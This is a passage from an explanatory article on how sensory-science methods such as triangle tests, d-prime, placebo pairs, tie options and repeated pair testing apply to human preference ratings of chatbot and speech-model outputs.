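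The utterance mattered even more. Scores for individual utterances ranged from 34 percent, which is what guessing would produce, to 100 percent. If every utterance were equally hard, nearly all scores would fall between 58 and 82 percent with about 56 judgments each, so chance explains little of this range. The variation between utterances also makes the pairings difficult to rank, since each pairing used a different set.

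In a separate block, the same people heard two clips and chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or "No preference". They chose one of the clips in 68 percent of trials. Jepsen and Jensen call this slightly less than the share of correct triangle tests, but that share falls to 55 percent when corrected for lucky guesses. The 13-point gap doesn't prove that listeners had preferences without perceiving a difference. Comparing two clips is easier than finding the odd one among three, so they may have noticed more differences in the preference block.

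Listeners could tell MambAttention's output from clean speech, but on average they liked the two equally. They preferred both to the other three systems, MeanFlowSE, StoRM and MP-SENet, and had no clear favourite among those three. MambAttention and MeanFlowSE were the hardest pair to tell apart, even though listeners preferred MambAttention. Listeners expressed a preference in 84 percent of trials comparing MeanFlowSE with clean speech, but in only 51 percent of trials comparing it with StoRM.

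Engineers in this field rely heavily on automatic quality scores. Jepsen and Jensen checked whether listeners told clips apart better, or stated a preference more often, when the clips' scores were further apart. They also checked whether listeners preferred the clip with the better score. The table gives some of their rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

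| Automatic score | Finding the odd clip | Picking a side | Which side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQUIM estimate of intelligibility | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| SCOREQ | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Distill-MOS | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| SI-SDR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| PESQ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

PESQ is one of the most popular of these scores, but a difference in PESQ is almost useless for predicting whether people will hear a difference. The comparison puts PESQ and SI-SDR at a slight disadvantage, because Jepsen and Jensen tested those two without the clean-speech pairings, some of which were the easiest to tell apart. Each combination also had only about 19 judgments, so even a perfect score would have had a correlation below 1 with the results.

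### Cloned and frustrated voices

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell a real voice from an AI copy. Three listeners heard a clip from a recorded meeting and a synthetic version of the same words in the same voice, and were asked to pick the real one. With Qwen3-TTS, Alibaba's speech model, they picked the clone in 27 percent of rounds (a d-prime of about 0.9) or 36 percent (about 0.5), depending on how the researchers had given the model the voice. Guessing would have led them to pick it in about 50 percent. Clones from three other systems fooled them in at most 9 percent of rounds, which implies a d-prime of 1.9 or more.

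The listeners then described how they had recognized the clones. All three mentioned background sounds, such as other people talking, and two mentioned breathing and microphone noise. They were therefore partly judging the recordings rather than the voices, and adding meeting-room noise to the clones might have fooled them more often.

Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested a subtler difference by having a speech system read the same neutral sentences in a calm voice and in a frustrated one. Ten people heard single 15-second excerpts and labelled each one neutral or frustrated. They labelled 56 percent of the frustrated excerpts and 25 percent of the neutral ones as frustrated. They were right in 653 of 1,000 judgments, with a d-prime of 0.81.

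All ten scored above chance, nine of them significantly. They would probably have looked much worse in a triangle test, where a d-prime of 0.81 produces only about 39 correct answers in 100. Eight AI models that accept speech input did no better than chance on the same excerpts.

### Chatbot against chatbot

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no triangle, ABX or odd-one-out test in which people compared text from two chatbots, or from a full model and a compressed copy of it. Such a test may exist elsewhere, perhaps inside a company.

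AI outputs do have detectable differences. Software that Sun, Yin and colleagues trained identified the right chatbot out of five for 97 percent of texts. By late 2026, this no longer took special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked existing models who had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98 percent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model tested exceeded 35 percent for eight other developers.

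These figures don't measure what people would notice. Sun, Yin and colleagues gave their software 10,000 examples from each chatbot, whereas a rater may never have thought about the difference. Even the software did poorly on closely related models. It could tell the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from the 32-billion version only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

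Developers compress models to save memory, storing each internal number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and hope that users won't notice. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) reports whether people preferred the outputs of compressed or full models on difficult prompts. Averaged over French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, the 8-bit version won about 49 percent of comparisons with the full model, and a 4-bit version won about 45 percent. If the 4-bit result isn't due to chance, some raters must have perceived a difference. The 8-bit result could mean that nobody perceived one, or that tastes were evenly divided.

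*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained a language model to recognise from a text how compressed the model that wrote it was. Given one text each from the 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions, it reliably identified the 4-bit text but confused the other two. People would plausibly miss a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit too, although nobody seems to have checked. The paper excluded cases in which all three versions gave identical answers. A test with human raters should include them, because users will also get identical answers, and excluding them would make the switch look more noticeable than it is.

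### Human against machine

Researchers have more often asked people whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who rated each text on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of human and machine texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, and Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell the two apart.

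The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. About 98 percent of the texts came from machines, so only about 46 judgments could have been of human writing. With so few, the true gap could be as large as 0.33, which would mean people pick the human text in about 59 pairs out of 100. The paper also states that each participant judged at least five texts, but that would make more than 5,000 judgments, which is more than it reports.

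People who said they knew a lot about fake news scored better. But anyone who tends to answer "machine" will score well when nearly every text is machine-made, so familiarity with fake news may simply have made people more suspicious.

In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read transcripts of counselling sessions, two thirds of them with an AI as the therapist, and judged 56 percent correctly. They also answered "AI" 56 percent of the time, and someone who did that at random would be right in 52 percent of cases. The paper instead uses a chance level of 67 percent, which is the score for answering "AI" every time. The experts called 57 to 60 percent of the AI transcripts "AI", and 51 percent of the human ones. The corresponding d-primes are roughly 0.2, which is very low but not below chance.

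*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy was clearly above chance in only two of 24 results for text and in all three for voices. But the review calculated its margins of error from the number of raters, and some studies had very few. When two poetry critics both recognised an AI poem, the result counted as inconclusive, with an interval from 34 to 100 percent. So did the result for two people who assessed personal statements for a physical therapy course, although they were right 97 and 99 percent of the time. Many of these results are inconclusive because the study was small, so they are weak evidence of what readers can perceive.

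In some larger tests, people could tell AI outputs from human ones. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators judged 87.6 percent of about 9,000 examples correctly. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats told AI participants from humans with 72 percent accuracy, perhaps partly because the AI messages were much longer. Warning people also seems to help. In one small study that Ramos includes, people who were warned that they might be talking to a chatbot identified their partner correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who were not warned.

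### Discriminating and attributing

To do well on a test of authorship, a reader has to perceive a difference between human and AI writing (discriminating) and then know which is which (attributing). A reader who can discriminate but attaches the wrong labels will score below chance.

In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed each of 1,634 people five poems by a famous poet, such as Emily Dickinson or T.S. Eliot, and five that ChatGPT had written in the same poet's style. People labelled 46.6 percent of the poems correctly. With 16,340 judgments, a score that far below 50 percent is almost impossible by chance, so people must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem but taken it as a sign of the wrong author.

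The effect is small, equivalent to a d-prime of about 0.17 with the labels reversed. But when 696 other people rated ten of the poems for quality, the AI poems scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale, or 0.67 standard deviations. All five AI poems scored higher than all five human ones, which would happen by chance once in 252 times. The readers evidently perceived a difference, but asking them who wrote the poems revealed very little of it.

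According to Nature Asia, Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the AI poems better because they found them easier to understand. In their account, people expected to prefer human poetry, so they concluded that the poems they liked were human. When explaining their answers, people complained 144 times that a human poem "doesn't make sense", compared with 29 times for AI poems.

The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, suggests the opposite order, in which readers first decide from the style which text is human and then prefer it for that reason. This may well happen in quizzes that compare human and AI writing, but it can't easily explain the whole gap in the poetry ratings, because about two thirds of those raters had been told that all ten poems had the same kind of author.

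Wrong labels can also completely hide people's ability to tell texts apart. Suppose 100 readers all notice that one kind of text is smoother. If half of them take smoothness as a sign of AI and the other half as a sign of a human author, they will be right 50 percent of the time on average, the same as if they had guessed. Testing each reader several times would reveal this, because some would be right, and others wrong, far more often than guessing would produce. A triangle test avoids the problem by asking only which of three texts has a different source.

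Preferences can also split evenly when readers can tell the options apart. In a New York Times quiz, readers chose between passages by well-known writers and Claude's versions of them. *Problems with AI prose*, a blog post about the quiz, reports that readers split 50 to 50 over a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and 52 to 48 over one from Elizabeth Bishop's "The Fish". McCarthy's passage is about war, and Claude's is about a church without a roof. Bishop describes a fish, and Claude describes an owl. The subjects are so different that nobody could have mistaken one passage for the other.

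Raters in a preference study need to perceive a difference between the outputs, but they don't need to know who wrote them. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and members of the public did much better than chance at recognising whether a therapist or a chatbot had written an answer. Those who could tell did not rate the answers significantly differently from those who couldn't. This is weak evidence that being able to tell makes no difference to ratings, but it fits the idea that people can judge an answer without working out where it came from.

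## What do people answer when the two options are the same?

When researchers ask people to choose between two identical products, most people name a favourite. Sensory scientists use such comparisons to measure how often people state a preference when the products don't differ. They might serve two bowls of chips from the same bag, without saying so, and ask which is better. They call this a placebo pair because it lacks a difference between the products, just as a sugar pill lacks the drug being tested.

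### Chips, juices and cookies

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 people pairs of identical samples. In several of the experiments, people tried potato chips, and the answer sheet had one tie option, "no preference". Only about 30 percent chose it, and its position on the sheet made no significant difference. The other 70 percent reported preferring one sample. Shoppers in a well-known experiment similarly picked favourites among identical stockings.

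When two samples are identical, the share of people who report no preference depends a good deal on which answers they are offered. Earlier research had reported that 40 percent choose each sample and 20 percent choose "no preference", but Jeon and colleagues did not always find that split. When they offered two or three "no preference" answers instead of one, up to about 60 percent of people chose one of them.

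Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options for chips*, compared different ways of asking people what they prefer. People tried identical and different pairs of chips, orange juices and cookies. Some questions asked for a favourite or "no preference". Others asked for scores, either on a nine-point scale of liking or on a six-point scale that combined liking with willingness to buy. Most people reported a preference between identical samples. Scoring produced slightly fewer of these false preferences than asking for a favourite, and the six-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of points. Two samples are more likely to get the same score when there are only six to choose from, so the shorter scale probably hides some false preferences without preventing them.

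One reason people state a preference between identical samples is that being asked to pick a favourite reasonably leads them to assume the samples differ. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014) used unusual instructions and questions to push people towards answering "no preference". They measured the effect by screening, which keeps only the participants who ignore such cues when judging an identical pair. Screening usually leaves 20 to 35 percent of participants, but with the reversed instructions it left 80 to 90 percent. The first range describes such tests in general, so the people and products may have differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that pressure to answer causes many false preferences. However, instructions that make "no preference" the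 expected answer could also discourage people from reporting a weak but real preference.

Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, found that screening excluded fewer people when some of the answer choices were about buying the product instead of liking it. Besides losing raters, screening can select them by chance. If everyone has the same one-in-five chance of answering "no preference", about a fifth of the group will pass, and their other answers will be no more trustworthy than anyone else's. A second pair of identical options would show whether the same people pass again.

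A "no preference" answer is also ambiguous. Lam, King and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, used fruit drinks with 7 and 8 percent sugar and chips with normal and reduced salt. In one test, people judged a pair of different samples and a pair of identical ones. In another they tasted three samples, two of them the same, and in a third they tasted four, two of each kind. Anyone without a preference in the last two tests then had to try to tell the samples apart. Fewer than 30 percent chose "no preference" in any of the tests, and some of those people could tell the samples apart while others couldn't. A few presumably guessed correctly, but the result fits the earlier point that someone can perceive a difference without caring about it.

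### The identicality norm

Researchers usually test for a preference by checking whether the votes for A and B differ from 50/50. They can also compare the number of ties with the number for an identical pair, which shows how many to expect when there is no difference. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, use the term "identicality norm" for the share of stated preferences expected for identical products in a category.

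Suppose 100 people compare orange juice with and without pulp. Of these, 47 prefer it with pulp, 47 prefer it without and 6 have no preference. The votes for the two juices are equal, so a test against 50/50 finds nothing. But if identical juices give 40/20/40, there are far fewer ties than expected. A chi-squared test adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

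$$\chi^2 = \frac{(47-40)^2}{40} + \frac{(6-20)^2}{20} + \frac{(47-40)^2}{40} = 12.25$$

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time if the juices were identical. People probably noticed the pulp and differed on whether they preferred juice with it. Christensen and colleagues point out that the norm can reveal groups with opposing preferences even when each person answers only once.

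The norm is itself an estimate. Christensen and colleagues found that the first test proposed for this comparison gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. The calculation above shows how this can happen, because it treats the norm as exact when both sets of answers vary by chance. If the norm came from 100 people and the other results from a different 100, the calculation would find a difference between identical products about 22 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent level. With the norm from 1,000 people and the other results still from 100, the error rate would be about 7 percent.

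One remedy is to treat both sets of answers as samples. If the norm in the juice example came from 100 people, the p-value would rise from 0.002 to 0.013, which is still significant. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests and identified two that control false positives at typical sample sizes and detect real differences well. If the same people judge both pairs, the analysis also has to account for the correlation between their answers.

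The norm also has to come from similar raters. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people. On identical pairs, 24 percent of the Americans' answers were "no preference", compared with 9 percent of the Japanese answers. If a researcher compared the Japanese answers with the American norm, the lower rate of "no preference" would look like strong evidence that the identical juices differed.

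### A threshold for calling a tie

Pressure to answer doesn't have to be the whole explanation for false preferences. In the d-prime model, two identical samples almost never make exactly the same impression, so one of them usually does seem a little better at that moment. Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, describe a version of the model with a tie option. It has two parameters. The first, δ, is the true distance between the options, here in how much people like them. The second, τ, is the smallest perceived difference that a rater will report as a preference. The perceived difference varies around δ with a standard deviation of √2, as in the 2-AFC test. A rater chooses A if it is above τ, B if it is below −τ, and "no preference" if it is in between:

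$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta-\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

For an identical pair, δ is zero. If 40% of answers favor each option and 20% are ties, then Φ(−τ/√2) = 0.40, so τ is about 0.36. This is roughly a third of the standard deviation of the noise in a single impression, so noise alone is usually enough to produce a preference.

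If people instead like A more by a distance of 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, 54 percent choose A, 19 percent choose "no preference" and 27 percent choose B. A gets twice as many votes as B, but the share of ties has fallen by only about one percentage point. At a distance of 1, 67 percent choose A, 16 percent choose "no preference" and 17 percent choose B. Even then, a researcher who looked only at the ties could easily miss that people prefer A.

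The same is true when tastes are divided. A shortage of ties can reveal strong opposing tastes, but a normal number of ties doesn't rule out mild ones. The model predicts the 47/6/47 result for the juices if half the group prefers pulp and the other half dislikes it, with a distance of about 2.2 in each direction. If both halves had milder preferences, with a distance of 0.5, the result would be roughly 41/19/41, which is almost impossible to distinguish from the norm.

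In the experiments by Jeon and colleagues, offering extra "no preference" answers raised the share of ties from about 30 to as much as 60 percent, which in this model means that τ rose from about 0.5 to 1.2. The answer sheet can't have changed how the chips tasted, so τ must depend on people's willingness to call a tie as well as on what they can perceive.

### Ties in Bradley-Terry models

The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula has no place for ties. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold like the one above. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, use their formula to train language models on ties as well as wins. With scores *r* for the two options, it is

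$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi\, e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where φ is at least 1. If φ is exactly 1, there are no ties and the formula is the original one. Otherwise the two chances of winning add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. For equally good options that chance is (φ − 1)/(φ + 1), so 20 percent ties would mean a φ of 1.5.

Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970. With λ = *eʳ* as the strength of each option, the chance of a tie is

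$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + \nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}$$

and A and B divide the rest in proportion to their strengths. A ν of 0.5 gives 20 percent ties between equals.

If two chatbots are 100 points apart on Arena's scale, the higher-rated one would win about 64 percent of the time without ties, or 1.78 times as often as the other. With ties, Rao and Kupper's formula predicts that it wins 54 percent of the time, ties 19 percent and loses 27 percent. Davidson's formula predicts 52, 19 and 29 percent.

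These numbers are close, but deleting the ties has a different effect in each model. In Davidson's model, the leader still wins 1.78 times as often as its opponent, so its lead stays at 100 points. In Rao and Kupper's model, the leader now wins 1.99 times as often, and its lead grows to about 120 points. Whether ties can be safely ignored therefore depends on how raters decide to call them.

Analysts can also model an advantage for whichever option comes first. *Paired comparisons with ties* does this for a trial of four anaesthetic creams, in which patients had to apply one cream before the other.

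Neither formula makes the tie rate a good measure of how close two chatbots are. If equal models tied 20 percent of the time, Rao and Kupper's formula would still predict a tie rate of 19.5 percent for Arena's first- and fiftieth-ranked models, which are 55 points apart.

### Ties in AI preference data

Guo and colleagues found that ties made up 29.4 percent of an early public set of votes from Chatbot Arena. That figure may include "both are bad" votes.

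The 29.4 percent is about the same share as for identical potato chips, but this doesn't show that most Arena voters were guessing, because the voters, the outputs and the answer options were all different. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how often the same voters call a tie when both answers come from the same model. Nobody seems to have published that.

Ties were more common in a small study, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026). Eight people each compared 12 pairs of answers to ambiguous questions, after reading what the user had meant. The raters marked 39 of the 96 pairs as equally good. When they chose a winner, an automatic score favoured the same answer in 41 of 57 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the score tracks quality when a person perceives a difference.

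However, people can notice a difference between two answers and still find them equally good. The same paper also quotes three chatbots' answers to who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both name Edmund Gwenn, who was in the 1947 film, but Claude adds that Richard Attenborough played the role in the 1994 remake. Someone who had the 1947 film in mind might easily notice the addition and still call the two answers equally good.

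Many datasets omit such judgments. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 votes from people who had each tried two AI-built web apps. To keep data quality high, they removed all ties and every pair in which the two outputs differed by less than 5 percent of their characters. This suited their aim of testing whether software can predict clear human choices. But doing well on these votes does not show that software can recognize when people would have no preference.

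Chi and colleagues removed pairs that were too similar. Real users had already voted on those pairs, so they could have served as a rough test of how people answer when the two options are the same. The pairs would first have needed checking to confirm that they looked and worked alike, because changing a few characters of code can break a button or turn a whole page red.

Some other datasets record ties as wins. UltraFeedback is a training set scored by GPT-4 instead of people, and Guo and colleagues found that 17 percent of its pairs have equal scores. A popular version labels a winner and a loser in each pair, even though 12.1 percent of its pairs have equal scores. In one of these, both answers describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5, but the dataset labels one of them as preferred.

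### When more than one answer is reasonable

Forced choice also discards information when raters can tell the options apart but think either could be right. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare forced choice with a format in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose 100 people make a forced choice between answers A and B, and 60 pick A. Those 60 might find only A acceptable, and the other 40 only B. The same votes would result if 20 people found only A acceptable and the other 80 accepted either answer and split evenly. If the developer ships A, 40 people get an answer they find unacceptable in the first case, and nobody does in the second.

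Guerdan and colleagues express the problem as

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here θ is the share of raters who hold each possible set of acceptable answers, such as "only A" or "A and B". *E* describes how lapses of attention change those sets, *F* describes which option raters pick when they would accept several, and *O* is the resulting share of votes for each option. Many combinations of *F* and θ produce the same *O*, so we can't tell from forced-choice votes alone what raters would accept.

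This matters when developers use human votes to choose an AI judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of people. Suppose people who would accept either answer usually choose "no", and an AI judge that would also accept either usually chooses "yes". The judge will seem to disagree with people even though it accepts the same answers. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The model that ranked best by the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one they chose after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. Those were yes-or-no ratings of single texts, so the effect may be quite different in size for pairwise preferences, but their framework covers both.

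Their analysis also shows that adding "maybe" to a yes-or-no question recovers the lost information only if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. A "tie" button needs a similar rule. Otherwise one rater will use it for "I can't see a difference", another for "I see one and don't care", and a third for "it depends what the user wanted".

### Same-system pairs

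Exact copies are hard to use as an identical pair when the outputs are texts. As in a triangle test, a rater can compare the words, and anyone who does will notice within seconds that the texts are identical and call a tie. The tie shows that the rater was paying attention, but not how they would judge two differently worded answers of equal quality. The rater may also become suspicious of later pairs.

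The identical pairs usually used in food research aren't exact copies. Two chips from one bag differ in shape and salt, which is why Jeon and colleagues call such samples "putatively identical". The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a same-system pair, meaning two answers that one chatbot generated independently for the same prompt. The answers usually differ in wording, so the pair looks like any other comparison. If the researcher randomizes which answer goes on which side and which one is labeled A, neither label can have an advantage on average.

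A researcher comparing an old chatbot with a new one would mix three kinds of pairs: old against new, old against old, and new against new. Both kinds of same-system pair are needed because one chatbot's answers may vary more than the other's. Raters should not know which kind they are judging. The same-system pairs then show how often to expect ties from these raters, with these prompts and answer buttons, when both answers come from the same chatbot. A norm from another study can't show this.

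A rater who prefers one of two answers from the same system is not necessarily wrong, because one answer may contain a mistake or a better joke. These real differences also make ties rarer. With a threshold of 0.36, raters would call a tie on 20 percent of exact copies if they didn't notice that the answers were identical. They would call a tie on only 14 percent of same-system pairs if the chatbot's answers vary in quality as much as people's impressions do.

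Same-system pairs are the right baseline for testing whether people prefer one chatbot to another, because any comparison between chatbots also includes the variation among each chatbot's own answers. They don't directly measure how often people guess, but a researcher can learn more about that by showing each pair to several people. If nearly everyone picks the same answer, the two answers probably differ in quality. If the votes are close to even on pair after pair, the raters may be guessing, or they may have different tastes.

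### Is a tie option worth offering?

Sensory scientists have not settled on whether to let people answer "no preference." The 2012 edition of ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* allows either a forced choice or a "no preference" option. The 2021 review *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* recommends including the option because it makes the results easier to interpret.

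In the threshold model, letting raters call a tie hardly weakens the evidence about which option they prefer. The table shows the expected results for 100 raters who like A more by a distance of 0.5, at four levels of willingness to call a tie. The last column gives the expected strength of the evidence for A after the researcher drops the ties. It is the difference between the votes for A and B, divided by the square root of their sum, and values above 1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level.

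| Ties on an identical pair | τ | A / tie / B | A's share without ties | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (forced choice) | 0 | 64 / 0 / 36 | 64% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 54 / 19 / 27 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 1.19 | 31 / 57 / 12 | 73% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 1.81 | 18 / 77 / 5 | 78% | 2.6 |

The evidence for A is about as strong when raters can call a tie as when they must choose, even if most of them call a tie. The votes lost to ties come mostly from raters who saw very little difference, and they would have chosen B almost as often as A.

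A more serious problem, shown in the fourth column, is that A's share of the remaining votes rises from 64 to 78 percent even though people's preference for A stays the same. If two studies differ in their instructions or in whether they offer a tie option, their preference margins are not comparable once ties are dropped. A study should therefore report the number of votes for A, votes for B and ties.

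Researchers who need a single percentage can also split ties evenly, split them in proportion to the other votes, or drop them, according to the market research magazine Quirk's. In the second row of the table, an even split gives A about 64 percent, close to the forced-choice result. The other two methods both give 67 percent. Splitting in proportion is worse than dropping because it counts people who had no preference as extra votes for the leader and makes the sample look larger than it was.

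In the model, raters call a tie only when they perceive little difference. But paid raters with a hundred long answers to read may press "tie" to save effort. These ties waste good comparisons, and they may be most common for the longest and hardest prompts, in which case dropping them would tilt the results towards easy ones. A forced choice removes the tie shortcut, although a tired rater can still click at random.

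A tie option also leaves most guesses in the data. If raters split 40/20/40 between the first output, a tie and the second output when there is no difference, four fifths of their answers still look like preferences. Offering the option still seems better on balance. A forced choice would turn the remaining fifth into apparent preferences too, and comparing the tie rate for two systems with the rate when both outputs come from the same system can reveal strongly divided tastes. The tie button's label should make clear whether it means "I can't tell these apart" or "I can, but neither is better", because a developer deciding whether users would notice a new version needs to know which one a rater meant.

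## How can a real preference be separated from a guess?

When 59 percent of raters choose output A over output B, some of those votes may be guesses. A simple model sorts the judgments into two kinds. In a share *D* of them, the discrimination share, the rater perceives a difference and picks A with probability π. In the rest, the rater guesses and picks A with probability *b*. A's expected share of the votes is then

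$$P(A) = D\pi + (1-D)\,b$$

Statisticians call this a mixture model. Suppose guesses fall evenly on both sides, so *b* is 1/2. If raters perceive a difference in 30 percent of judgments and pick A in 80 percent of those, A gets 59 percent of the votes (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5). A also gets 59 percent if they perceive a difference in 90 percent and pick A in 60 percent of those (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5). A single preference question yields one percentage, which can't determine both *D* and π.

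*Users as Annotators* (2025) applies the same model to people who compare answers while using a chatbot. Each user gets a number η between 0 and 1, and picks the first answer with probability 1/2 + η(*p* − 1/2), where *p* is the probability for a perfectly attentive user. This is the mixture formula with η in place of *D*, *p* in place of π and *b* set to 1/2. The paper treats a low η as a sign of a casual user who clicks at random, but careful users would also get a low η if they couldn't see the differences reflected in *p*.

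### Asking the same people twice

Suppose each rater judges the same pair again after forgetting the first answer. A rater who perceives the difference and has a stable preference gives the same answer. A guesser picks A twice with probability *b*² and B twice with probability (1 − *b*)². The expected retest agreement, the share of comparisons in which the rater picks the same option again, is therefore

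$$R = D + (1-D)\left(b^2 + (1-b)^2\right)$$

When *b* is 1/2, guessers repeat themselves half the time. The two cases that gave the same 59 percent now look very different:

| | A both times | B both times | One of each | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 0.3, π = 0.8 | 41.5% | 23.5% | 35% | 65% |
| *D* = 0.9, π = 0.6 | 56.5% | 38.5% | 5% | 95% |

An analyst can also work backwards. With even guessing, *D* = 2*R* − 1, and the first formula then gives π.

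*Consumer Testing*, an early guide for cosmetic chemists, calls this method repeated pair testing. The samples get new code labels in the second round so that people don't recognize them. Moody, of Burke Marketing Research, gives a worked example with 250 people and two oatmeal recipes. In the first round, 55 percent pick A and 45 percent pick B. Over both rounds, 97 people pick A twice, 73 pick B twice and 80 switch, 40 in each direction. Retest agreement is 68 percent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also reports 68 percent, for 75 comparisons of chatbot answers.

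If the 80 switchers were guessing, about 80 other guessers must have repeated their answer by luck. That leaves 90 people, or 36 percent, who could tell the recipes apart. Subtracting 40 lucky guessers from each side leaves 57 who prefer A and 33 who prefer B, so A's share is 63 percent.

This estimate is much less precise than the original 55 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, because it rests on a small group whose size is itself uncertain. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), which compares ways of combining such questions, puts the minimum at about 400 people for a margin of 5 points, and more when fewer people can tell the options apart. With two rounds of the same pair, the case in the table where raters perceive the difference 90 percent of the time would need about 440 people, and the 30 percent case about 3,400.

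### When raters who see the difference change their answers

The retest formula assumes that a rater who perceives the difference once will perceive it again. *Measuring Simple Preferences* makes the weaker assumption that each person has a constant chance of perceiving it on every trial. If that chance were 30 percent for everyone, raters would perceive the difference both times in only 9 percent of cases. Retest agreement would be 54.5 percent, and the formula would give a *D* of 9 percent instead of 30.

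Raters can also change their preference between rounds even when they perceive the difference each time. Suppose they perceive the difference in 90 percent of comparisons but pick their usual favourite in only 79 percent of those comparisons, and that A is the usual favourite for about two thirds of raters. Two rounds would then give the same results as the first row of the table, and the analyst would conclude that raters perceived a difference in 30 percent of comparisons rather than 90.

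Repeating the comparison over more rounds helps separate preferences from guesses. If 30 percent of people always perceive the difference and the rest guess, then over four rounds 39 percent of people give the same answer every time, 35 percent split three to one and 26 percent split evenly. With the wavering raters, the figures are 36, 45 and 19 percent. A study of 400 people could distinguish these patterns, but a study of 50 probably couldn't. *Multiple preference tests can provide more information on consumer preferences* (Wilke, Cochrane and Chambers, 2006) asked people about the same two products four times, and many of them switched. The first round identified the right winner but didn't always show how strong the preference was.

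Raters who can't tell two outputs apart may not guess at random. Someone who always picks the left-hand output when unsure will choose the same output again if the pair is repeated in the same positions, but the other one if the positions are swapped. If the researcher swaps the positions in half of the repeats, guessers will agree with themselves 50 percent of the time on average, however strong the habit.

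Moody raises the harder problem that people who recognize the products may deliberately switch their choice to balance their answers, which would make *D* look too small. With text, I worry more that people will remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make *D* look too large. Showing people a pair of identical items twice can reveal how often they repeat their answer when there is no difference to perceive, but with text they would notice that the two items were exact copies.

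### Measuring discrimination and preference together

A researcher can measure *D* with a triangle test and then ask for a preference, instead of inferring *D* from switching. *Measuring Simple Preferences* compares two designs. In one, each person does two triangle tests and answers one preference question. In the other, each person judges the same pair four times. The triangle tests always give a better estimate of how well people discriminate and how much they vary. The four pairs usually give a better estimate of preference, and in the best case are four times as efficient. This makes sense, since a triangle answer doesn't show which product someone likes.

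The discrimination share from a triangle test, however, is too low to use directly in the mixture formula. At a d-prime of about 1, that share is 13 percent. If A gets 59 percent of the preference votes, the formula gives a π of 119 percent, which is impossible. The triangle test is harder than comparing two options, so raters perceive the difference in more of their preference judgments than the triangle score indicates.

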